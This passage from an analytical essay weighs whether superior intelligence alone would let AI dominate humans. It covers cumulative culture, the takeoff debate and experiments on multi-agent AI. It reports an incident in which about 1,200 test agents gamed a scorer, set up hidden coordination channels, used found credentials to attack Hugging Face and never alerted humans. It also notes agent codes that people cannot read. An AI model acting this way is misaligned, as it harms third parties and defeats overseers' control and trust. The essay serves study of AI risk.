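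Henrich's example of people without the right culture is an American expedition led by Lieutenant Isaac Strain in 1854. Strain's party of 27 set out to cross the rainforest of Panama and ignored advice from the local Cuna people. The men were experienced, cooperative and well supplied. Then their fishhook broke, so they couldn't catch fish, and they repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals. Six had died by the time a British survey team with Cuna guides rescued the rest. Monkeys with far smaller brains lived well in the same forest. As with Burke and Franklin, this may be an unusually bad case. But Strain's men lacked only local knowledge. They still had language, guns and what they had learned at home, and losing all of that would have been much worse.

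A large population is much less of an advantage without coordination. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues describe research by Gayo and colleagues on farmers in Chile's Atacama Desert over the last 2,000 years. The population tended to fall during wars and droughts and to grow when people were at peace and organised on a larger scale. This is weak evidence for the value of cooperation, since a drought would reduce a desert population anyway. The Spaniards' reliance on local allies in Mexico is clearer evidence.

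The human population could fall a long way before people lost their dominance over other animals. If 99% of people disappeared, 80 million would remain, about 18 times as many as when farming began. In Henrich's 2004 model, a hundredfold drop in the number of learners reduces the best person's lead over the average by 4.6β, where β measures how much learners' results vary. People would lose the hardest skills, as the Tasmanians may have done, and keep the easier ones. Modern industry would suffer more than the formula suggests because it needs many kinds of specialist at once. But if foragers did wipe out many of the largest land animals, dominance doesn't require a huge population.

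Losing equipment usually does the least lasting damage, as Japan's recovery from wartime bombing suggests. But if every tool vanished, people would immediately lose most of their power, and many would starve before they could rebuild. The survivors would still have a big advantage over chimpanzees, because they would know that metal, writing and vaccines were possible, and some would know how to start making them again.

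### Which are necessary, which multiply and which are results

Individual intelligence, cumulative culture and a basic willingness to cooperate all look necessary for human dominance. Intelligence has to pass a threshold, but nobody knows exactly where it is. People also have to tolerate non-relatives well enough to learn from and work with them, but they don't need a state.

Large populations and institutions help a society build up knowledge faster and use it on a larger scale, but they do little for species that accumulate no knowledge, such as krill and ants.

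Tools are mostly a result of the other ingredients, and so is today's large population. If the cultural brain hypothesis is right, part of human intelligence is also a result of culture. These results can in turn cause later changes. A tractor, for example, is a product of accumulated knowledge, and it frees farm workers to become engineers.

No ingredient has a fixed share of the credit, because the effect of each depends on how much of the others is present. In Yaman and colleagues' simulation, for example, semantic knowledge helped populations more if they could also copy. If one ingredient has to come first, cumulative culture is the best choice. It separates humans from chimpanzees, and it kept growing during the long period when brains did not. Coordination is a close second and explains more about conquest. It ranks lower overall because the kinds of coordination that grew most in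 the last 10,000 years, such as law and money, are products of culture.

The first step of the second species argument is therefore only partly right. Superior minds were necessary for humans to dominate other animals, and they account for much of the difference between people and chimpanzees, but they don't explain why that dominance took so long.

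## What carries over from the human case to AI

If superior minds were only part of what made humans dominant, a machine with a superior mind might not dominate humans. Katja Grace, who co-wrote AI Impacts' statement of the second species argument, also wrote one of the most detailed criticisms of it, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that AI systems would need much of what people get from living in a society, and that humans could decide how much of it to give them.

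### A Stone Age genius and an average American

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary present-day American. Alice could spend a whole day fetching a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob can do more without being cleverer because he has inherited other people's knowledge and equipment, and he lives among people who coordinate far better. They have banks and the internet, whereas Alice might occasionally go to a big meeting of several tribes.

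Even within one society, intelligence doesn't seem to bring overwhelming advantages. Grace notes that geniuses today live much like everyone else, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ.

On this view, an AI system that was as smart as a human but had nothing else would be about as powerful as Alice. A system twice as smart as any human could only earn a larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, not technology that is twice as good.

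Grace's other example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence. People who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent fantastic weapons quickly should compare it with all of those people rather than with one person.

Alice and Bob both have human brains, so comparing them shows that intelligence doesn't explain the difference between the Stone Age and today, but not that intelligence matters little. A chimpanzee living in Bob's house could make very little use of the banking system. The income figures have a similar weakness if people are all nearly alike in ability. Grace replies that they aren't, at least in chess, where the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 rating points and the gap between an amateur and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800.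 That is a fair answer for chess, but there is no comparable rating scale for the ability to gain power.

### Affordances

A person's power depends on their affordances, meaning what they are permitted or equipped to do, as well as their abilities. Grace points out that a person's power varies enormously depending on whether they have a job, are a citizen or are the president. Humans may choose to give AI systems few affordances.

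AI systems would also probably sell their work rather than build up a private stock of technology, for the same reason households do. But the money would go to their owners. A system that writes advertisements would gain influence only if it could slip something into the text that served its own goals.

Grace's best guess, however, is that AI systems "easily do better than humans" at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating with each other. If so, they could be in an even stronger position than the usual argument implies, and correcting the mistake about intelligence might change the conclusion very little. Her remaining claim is about speed. She expects AI of roughly human ability not to destroy the world immediately and to gain power less easily than people imagine, but thinks it could still take power in the long run.

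### Replies to Grace

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think it matters little what a slightly superhuman system could do, because people will keep building more capable ones. Some things people want, such as preventing all disease, may be harder than taking power from humanity. Competition also makes tasks harder. For example, an AI system that places political advertisements well might be enough to win an election, but only until the other party has one too.

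This reply works only if defences don't keep up. One modern soldier could defeat far more Inca warriors than one of Pizarro's men could, but no single soldier can seize a modern country, because other people have modern weapons too. Humans may be able to use some AI systems to restrain others. That would help much less if the systems cooperated against people, or improved faster than people could learn to supervise them.

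Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied briefly to Grace on Twitter, writing in part that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells from genetic instructions, show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist". He seems to have meant that the machinery for making extraordinary things is already everywhere, but people lack the understanding to give it the right instructions. That is a good answer to the idea that new technology always takes a huge workforce. It doesn't show that thinking is enough, since biologists usually have to make a protein and test it to find out whether it works as intended.

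A reader of Grace's post raised the simpler problem that an AI system can work with copies of itself. The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison if a company can run a hundred thousand copies of its best model. Grace accepts that a group on the scale of a society could achieve what a society does, and treats the total amount of AI thinking as an open empirical question. The Manhattan Project still partly supports her, because most of the money went on producing uranium and plutonium rather than designing the bombs, and even a hundred thousand scientists as able as von Neumann would have needed the factories.

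### Would AI need human diversity?

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) draws a more hopeful conclusion from cumulative culture. He calls the belief that humans succeed through sheer intelligence the "Martian model", after *The Martian*, a film in which a stranded astronaut survives by doing science. He thinks this model is false and that a more intelligent machine therefore wouldn't necessarily have greater intellectual powers than human society.

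Levy sees no reason why AI systems couldn't develop cumulative culture, and expects them to eventually be better at it than humans. But groups reason best when their members disagree. People are bad at finding flaws in their own theories and good at finding them in other people's, so a scientific community can reach the truth even though its members are biased. Groups whose members all think alike tend to become more extreme. AI systems would therefore have a reason to keep humans alive, and in good enough conditions to do research, as a source of different opinions. Levy adds that humans could keep up by adopting the systems' inventions.

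The experiments on group size and contact partly support Levy. In Derex and Boyd's virus game, only groups that had been split up for a while found the best remedies, but their members came from the same pool of students as everyone else. AI developers could similarly separate copies of a model, or train several models on different data. Separating copies might not work as well, since separation helps only if people or systems explore different ideas, and identical copies seem more likely to pursue the same ones. That is a reason to want variety, though it doesn't necessarily have to come from humans.

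Levy admits that AI systems might simulate diversity, but suggests that using existing human diversity could be more efficient. That may be true at first, but it becomes less likely as humans fall further behind, because a critic who can't follow the argument has less to add. Levy cites evidence that even ignorant dissent can help a group, but also says that humans would be more valuable if they didn't fall too far behind.

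The bigger problem is that humans could be useful to AI systems without having any control. Plant breeders keep seeds of old wheat varieties because they value the diversity, but the wheat has no control over what happens to it. AI systems also might need the opinions of only a few thousand people, not eight billion. Levy calls the argument far from decisive, and it offers only weak reassurance about loss of control.

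### Sudden progress

Humans became vastly more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, which is fast for evolution. If a modest change to the brain could cause that, a modest improvement to an AI system might also make it vastly more capable, and people could have little warning.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a 2018 blog post, quoted at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020). Chimpanzees did not evolve under much pressure to make technology or accumulate culture, so evolution may have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at both. Natural selection can't look ahead, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge that benefits everyone. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make useful systems, so they should find the simple improvements early, and usefulness should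 rise more smoothly.

Ngo thinks this is plausible but far from convincing, and splits it into two questions. Would simple changes make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? Will AI developers keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems? Ngo's rough confidence was 50% for the first and 30% for the second. Researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*, so a whole field can miss something important. Developers also don't understand in detail how their networks work. If they train for whatever is easiest to measure, they could miss valuable skills, much as evolution did.

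Ngo also considers whether other animals have so little culture because it isn't worth much until a species is good enough at other things, such as remembering and reading intentions. The models of copying fit this idea, because small gains in fidelity can bring large gains in accumulated knowledge. In that case, there could be a jump even if someone had been aiming at culture all along.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute Soares ran, read the same history as evidence of large returns to better minds. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of their impact on the environment. The abilities that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people were general enough to build a nuclear power plant. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change must be able to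 turn a chimpanzee-like mind into a far more general one. Yudkowsky concluded that AI developers could come across a similar change.

Human brains reached their modern size long before humans became dominant, so most of the gap in impact between humans and chimpanzees opened long after the gap in brains. This counts against the simplest reading of Yudkowsky's comparison, which credits the brain with everything people later did with it. But the delay is not very reassuring about AI. Humans first had to build up knowledge, while an AI system has it from the start. If the system could use that knowledge as well as people do, it wouldn't face the same delay.

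#### Pope's argument

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) starts from the same fact and concludes that a sudden jump is less likely. It argues against the "sharp left turn", Soares's term for a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields while the training meant to keep it safe stops working. Pope argues that the human jump happened because evolution had been wasting nearly everything that animals learned.

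When an animal dies, most of what it learned is lost, and only its genes carry over. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update per generation. If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. So once people could pass on what they learned, human progress could speed up without any sudden improvement in the individual brain.

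AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than millions of small ones that they then delete. They train each new model from scratch, but since each uses several times as much computing power as the last, reusing the old work would save comparatively little. Pope therefore sees no comparable store of wasted learning that AI could begin to use.

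Pope's figures are an illustration more than an estimate, because a brain update and an evolutionary step don't carry the same amount of information. They also make the human jump look more sudden than it was. Stone tools show clear accumulation by about 600,000 years ago. If culture was already 100,000 times as fast as evolution then, it is hard to see why people took another half-million years to spread across the world. Animals also pass on some of what they learn, as the chimpanzees in Zambia did with the peanut machine. So the ability to transmit knowledge probably wasn't the only thing missing.

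Pope doesn't rule out fast progress. AI systems could speed up AI research, or seek out new data that gives them useful abilities, for example by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists. The first has begun, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to test along the way.

#### Byrnes's reply

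Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on neuroscience, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, says that Pope explains only how ideas spread. Progress also requires people to pick out the good ideas and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will learn more mathematics without any new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense and their judgment improves as they work.

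On this view, AI systems that absorb human knowledge have only the first part. Once they can also judge ideas in any field and accumulate the good ones, they could come to know far more than humans do, just as people today know far more than the ancient Egyptians did. Byrnes guesses that the transition would take longer than a single training run, but perhaps only a couple of years.

When Byrnes wrote this, no AI system had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. AI systems have since helped to solve open problems in mathematics, which is strong evidence that AI can go beyond its training data. But software can check a mathematical proof, and Byrnes was mainly concerned with fields where no such check exists, such as military strategy or running a business.

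Pope is probably right that AI won't repeat the jump humans made when they stopped losing each generation's learning. But Byrnes distinguishes having a stock of knowledge from being able to extend it, and that distinction is the most useful part of this debate. Humans developed both together, so human history can't show how quickly AI will get from the first to the second.

### How AI differs from people

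AI systems start with much of the knowledge that humans took hundreds of thousands of years to build up, but they lack the hands that humans had from the beginning. The table gives a judgement of how each difference changes which ingredients limit a system.

| Difference | Less of a bottleneck | More of a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with much of what people have written | Cumulative culture | Individual intelligence, to go further |
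| Copies exactly | Numbers, for keeping skills | Numbers, for variety |
| Does not age | Cumulative culture | – |
| Runs fast | Individual intelligence | Accumulated tools |
| May lack tacit knowledge | – | Cumulative culture |
| May lack lasting memory | – | Cumulative culture |
| May lack legal standing | – | Social coordination |
| May lack a body | – | Accumulated tools |

People spend a growing part of their lives learning what others already know. An AI model does most of this learning once, during training, and every copy of the model then has that knowledge. Published knowledge therefore becomes easy to obtain, and the ability to judge it and add to it becomes relatively scarce.

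When someone copies a model's file exactly, the copying loss (α) and the spread of results (β) in Henrich's formula both become zero. A single copy is then enough to preserve a skill, which can't decay for lack of learners. But because no copy does better than the rest, copying each other doesn't make a million copies improve any faster than one. Some human improvements began as lucky mistakes, which exact copying rules out, so AI developers have to get variety elsewhere. Exact copying works only for a whole model. Passing a skill to a different model usually means training that model on examples, which is closer to human teaching.

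The number of AI copies that can run depends on chips and electricity, so for AI, population size is largely a matter of tools. A large population may also be less necessary for AI. In the cultural brain simulation, the penalty for having a brain rises with the square of its size, so four half-size brains carry the same total penalty as one full-size brain but have twice its capacity. That favours spreading knowledge among many individuals. If the cost of an AI system rises only in proportion to its size, one very large model might do work that humans had to divide among many people.

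The Polar Inuit lost the kayak because of an epidemic, but a stored model can't lose its skills that way because it doesn't age. Developers often replace their models, though, and anything a model learned in use can be lost with it unless someone has saved that knowledge.

Speed helps most where thinking takes up most of the time. If thinking takes a fifth of a project's time, doing it instantly makes the whole project only 1.25 times as fast. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines, where designing one in an hour instead of a day would achieve little because the main obstacles are now testing, factories and official approval.

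Some knowledge isn't written down. Grace mentions a factory owner who benefits from the builders' expertise without having any record of it, and Levy doubts that books can capture everything skilled people know how to do. The Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machines without Soviet training lacked this kind of knowledge. AI systems could learn some of it by watching people work, if people allowed them to.

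Memory may be a more serious limit. Byrnes notes that a person who realises a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and that textbooks leave out ideas that have failed. The models publicly available in early 2025 could drop a mistaken belief only within a context window (the amount of text a model can use at once) or when their developers retrained them. A thousand copies could each learn the same lesson and lose it at the end of the task. Written notes help, but a system has to find and reread them. Without some lasting memory, AI systems can draw on human culture but can't easily build up their own.

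Legal standing is the one item in the table that governments can decide directly. An AI system that can't own property or sign contracts has to work through people, so coordinating with humans is a bottleneck even if coordinating with its own copies is easy. But it may not need rights of its own. Cortés had no authority over the Aztecs, so he ruled through their emperor, Moctezuma. Competition could also weaken the legal limit, because a company that lets AI agents spend money without asking may work faster than one that requires approval. AI systems could therefore gain many affordances without anyone deciding that they should have power.

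AI systems lack bodies, so they are limited most by their access to tools, at least for now. An AI system that can pay or persuade people can get them to do physical work for it, much as the Spaniards relied on Tlaxcalan warriors. It would lose that help if people stopped cooperating, and people still run the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep it working.

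## Knowledge sharing and coordination among AI agents

An AI agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools over many steps. If agents improve on notes left by earlier agents, they could build up a culture even if the model itself has no lasting memory. Researchers have started to test this by putting agents in small artificial worlds and observing what they keep.

### Notes that outlive their authors

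The simulation in *TerraLingua* (2026) starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. They all run on the same mid-sized open model but have different personality traits. An agent needs food to survive, lives for at most 100 steps and can spend energy to produce offspring. It can also leave short notes on the grid, which others can read, edit or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of this world, five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. In one version, agents could write notes but never see them.

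When agents could read the notes, they built on them. In one run, early greetings and offers to cooperate led to a list of shared projects, then to rules for sharing energy, and finally to a detailed plan that drew on other agents' food maps. In the standard version of the world, the longest chain of notes averaged 175 steps. Nearly all the changes were small, since only about 0.2% of the notes counted as highly original.

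Chains were bound to stay short when the notes were invisible, because an agent can't build on something it can't see. Survival is a better test of whether the notes were useful, and populations that could read them lasted 1,671 steps on average, compared with 2,251 for those that couldn't. The researchers suggest that having no notes to read made the agents' decisions easier, but with five runs per version, the difference could also be chance. Either way, the agents produced a growing archive but nothing that clearly helped them live longer, whereas better spears and fires did help people. They had little opportunity to do more, because a note could change the world only by influencing whoever read it.

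The process broke down easily in other versions. When the instructions encouraged creativity, agents wrote more notes than in any other version, neglected to find food and died out after about 108 steps. When food was plentiful and agents could see further into their own past, the longest chains averaged only 102 steps, but those populations lasted about 420 steps, so their chains had much less time to grow. Chain lengths are approximate because a Claude model judged which notes drew on which.

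### Codes that weaker models can learn but not create

Agents can also pass on their own inventions. In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander et al., 2026), pairs of agents treated a fictional alien. One agent could see the symptoms and the other had the instructions, so they had to talk, and each character they sent used up one second. With 2,000 seconds per round, pairs of strong commercial models wrote in plain English and succeeded 92% of the time.

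English was too slow when the models had only 150 seconds, so the strong models invented codes if they could discuss earlier rounds during the breaks. One pair reduced a 29-word instruction to "@L12gA". The codes had something like grammar, because partners could understand some combinations they had never used before. But the codes weren't very reliable, and most attempts under the time limit still failed. Two weaker open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, never developed a code or succeeded in 150 seconds.

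Next, the researchers replaced one member of an experienced pair with a newcomer. The newcomer could see up to ten earlier rounds in which the pair had used its code, but not the discussions in which they had agreed on it. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. They also asked what symbols meant, mostly ones they couldn't break down into familiar parts. Llama newcomers succeeded far less often, but they also did better after seeing more rounds, and a few runs went fairly well.

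Llama was therefore in much the same position as the chimpanzees in Zambia that learned to use the peanut machine by watching others. If this holds more widely, a few strong models could give a large population of weaker ones abilities they would never have developed on their own. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues reasonably conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. But the experiment stops after one handover, so it doesn't show newcomers improving a code and passing on the better version, which is the most important part of the ratchet.

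People can't read these codes without a lot of study, even though the agents had no reason to hide anything. A population of agents could become hard to supervise just because short messages are more efficient.

### Models that learn from models

Notes and examples change only what an agent reads, whereas training changes the model it runs on. When the training text comes from another model, some quality can be lost. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tracked this loss over ten generations in two small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them.

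Guo and colleagues measured how consistently the models used similar sentence structures for similar meanings. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they started with artificially regular text, the score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before dropping to 0.33. This suggests that the models cleaning up messy human text doesn't fully explain the early rise. Rare forms also disappeared before common ones.

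This score didn't decline in a variant where a larger model kept only the 70% of passages that best conveyed information to a reader. Keeping a random 70% didn't prevent the decline. These results fit the ratchet, which depends on selection as well as accurate copying. They also suggest that AI systems will accumulate knowledge most easily where something can check the quality of their work.

The test was harsher than normal practice because the models were small and old, and each generation learned only from the previous one's output. Including human writing in the training data would probably reduce the loss. Still, the results show that training a different model on a model's output can lose information that copying the original model's file would preserve.

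### Is a team better than one agent?

Each person added to a group brings another brain, but extra AI agents use computing power that a single agent could have used to think for longer. A fair comparison between a group of agents and a single agent therefore gives both the same total computing power.

On those terms, teams usually don't win. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared five kinds of team with single agents on questions that require combining several facts, giving both sides the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Single agents did as well or better, except when the researchers made it harder for them to use the text they were given. In *PACE* (2026), which pools comparisons from many studies, teams were ahead in only 24% of 360 comparisons with single agents that could make several attempts. In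 114 comparisons that controlled the amount of thinking or the number of rounds, teams were slightly behind on average. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, a team only tied with one agent even with two to three times the computing power.

The best evidence for teams comes from harder problems and larger numbers of agents. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The advantage was greatest where single agents rarely succeeded. On one task in formal mathematics, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best single agent scored 19.0. However, the comparison held the number of agents equal but not the number of tokens, so the teams may have used more computing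 power.

On each of the four tasks where the researchers tried both, ten separate teams did 8% to 30% better than one team of all 100 agents. In Derex and Boyd's virus game, partly connected groups of people also did better than fully connected ones.

#### Agents that think alike

Copies of one model are especially likely to make the same choice at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked 50 agents running on a GPT model to choose between two roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow the same travel tip made nearly all of them choose the same road. The average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't all end up on one road.

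A small difference between agents can be enough to help them coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide up their requests to complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on Google's Gemini completed an average of 5.0 jobs, which rose to 7.3 when the researchers gave each agent a different number. Giving all nine the same number helped much less, so the agents needed a reason to behave differently from one another. Different numbers didn't help Claude Haiku agents, which made the same choice in every condition.

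### Teams without anyone in charge

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model that behaves safely alone also behaves safely in a team. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

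Teams of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, gave much less weight to catching cases than a single agent did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7, and about one point lower with Sonnet 4.6. A program that treats fewer patients also costs less, so the teams were making a different tradeoff than the same model would have made alone, not simply doing the job worse.

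The main reason seems to be that each programmer looked after one part of the program and nobody looked after the whole. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it if they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation is weaker for a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. There, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at three points, so a model's record on one task is weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave on another.

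Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for safety and could change any other agent's work. All five models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may respond differently.

Teams have a different problem when their members work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one of its four settings, researchers shared a limited budget for overnight computing jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, teams achieved 30%, and teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10%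 in teams of sixteen.

Communication also failed in more ordinary ways. When agents arranged group meals and trips, one user always had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of cases, someone sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before the order was placed in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

Simple rules fixed much of this poor coordination. In some reruns of cases where Opus 5 teams had failed to honour the request, the researchers blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages. The teams then honoured it in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. In a simulated clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single coordinator's 84%. Human societies took thousands of years to develop laws and contracts, whereas an operator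 can give every agent a new rule at once. Poor coordination is therefore a weak long-term limit on what groups of AI agents can do. However, in both studies people diagnosed the problem and wrote the rules.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents wrote some of its own rules. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages through a shared internal service.

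The main message board began on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of them were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could deceive the scorer.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had AI agents search and summarise them. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5%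 of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues warn that the summaries may make the agents in the incident look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The message counts are more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents did and why.

#### How mailboxes caught on

At first, agents posted everything in one long list. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it on the board, but no other agent ever used it.

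About five hours later, another agent struggled with the number of entries in the main list and came up with the same idea, apparently without knowing about the earlier attempt. It asked others to put their replies in its mailbox. A few minutes later, it wanted to write to a second agent but found that this agent had no mailbox, so it posted in the main list as before. The second agent used the new mailbox about five hours later and then created its own.

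The clearest case of copying came about three hours later. One agent looked at a seven-minute-old mailbox, reasoned that its own messages would be easier to find in a similar one, and set one up. That mailbox eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

All of this took about 13 hours. Coming up with the idea took the agents very little effort, since they ran on models that had learned about email and inboxes from human writing. They still had to establish the habit of using mailboxes, and a mailbox is useless until somebody writes to it. The second attempt had two advantages over the first: the main list had become crowded, and a partner replied. Wijk and colleagues could trace only a few agents' reasoning in detail, so others may have copied the idea earlier.

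Another convention outlasted the agents that started it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding digital signatures to prove who had written a message. At least 19 agents sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A later set of agents found the board and adopted signatures too. This is closer to human culture than most laboratory results, because nobody asked for it and newcomers learned it from what earlier agents left behind.

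#### Delegation and volunteers

The agent that started the board had a limited budget for its run. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared, and the first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent decided to delegate, "not own everything". It gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

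However, most agents didn't need orders. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, while 25 were following an assignment or an agreed division of work. The agents had almost identical goals, unlike those in Paliskara and colleagues' study, which may be why they worked together so much better.

Some of the group's research required experiments that could ruin an agent's chance of passing. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and sometimes pressured them. In one early case, an agent tried something risky for the group and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it, so the group learned from the mistake even though the agent that made it could no longer describe it.

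Human groups often need punishment or gossip to get people to make sacrifices like these. The agents volunteered without much of either, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. But many volunteers believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also said training had taught the models to collaborate with other agents in some situations. Their generosity also had limits. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run it, but cancelled just before submitting its own work because it judged the risk too high.

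#### Where coordination failed

The agents developed rules for shared work, such as assigning owners to particular jobs, letting agents ask others to hold off and allowing them to veto a plan. These rules sometimes worked well. When the owner of a shared file disappeared, another agent looked up how long the group had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and took over only when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked it. In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to data. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the email was never sent.

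At other times the rules were a formality. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, then went ahead. Others overwrote shared files despite a request to wait. At least one agent accepted a signed message without checking the signature.

The group also spread mistakes. Its main coordinator and many others assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI wasn't using. The agents shared their knowledge on a board, but none of them had the evidence needed to correct this mistake. They were better at correcting errors they could test. When some agents predicted the timing of certain technical interruptions, others soon pointed out that the predictions had failed.

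No agent tried to alert a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it, though many had recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the "task [was] impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. This looks a lot like the behaviour in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, where agents saw a problem and treated it as somebody else's. A group that is good at pursuing a goal can still fail to notice that it shouldn't pursue it.

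#### What the group added

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This is plausible because some of the information came from volunteers who gave up their own chances, but no experiment has tested it. Hundreds of agents running for days also use a lot of computing power, so a proper test would compare the group with agents that had the same amount of computing power but couldn't communicate. Without that test, it is hard to separate the effect of organisation from the effect of having so many attempts.

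The end of the attack is similarly hard to interpret. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. They included all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. Activity then fell sharply, as it might if the attack had depended on those coordinators. But many ordinary participants had stopped at the same moment, and the remaining agents had less reason to continue because the attack had found little of use about the scorer. The remaining agents also kept organising, since the digital signatures date from the following day.

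The agents had no equipment of their own. They used OpenAI's computers, a computing account belonging to a customer of another company, and login details they had found online. On 13 July, Hugging Face cancelled the access they had been using. Some of the remaining agents took this for a technical fault and decided to wait for the service to come back.

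## What evaluators and safety frameworks measure now

After the attack on Hugging Face, people asked whether OpenAI's models had crossed the company's own threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High", the lower of its two levels. As Fortune (2026) reported, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if such an attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought that Critical might require a worse vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI later concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a newer model.

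A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a risk changes in kind and a company has to respond in a predetermined way. Companies write these thresholds in words and then have to decide which test results meet them, so disagreements about whether a model has reached one are hard to settle.

### Thresholds for loss of control

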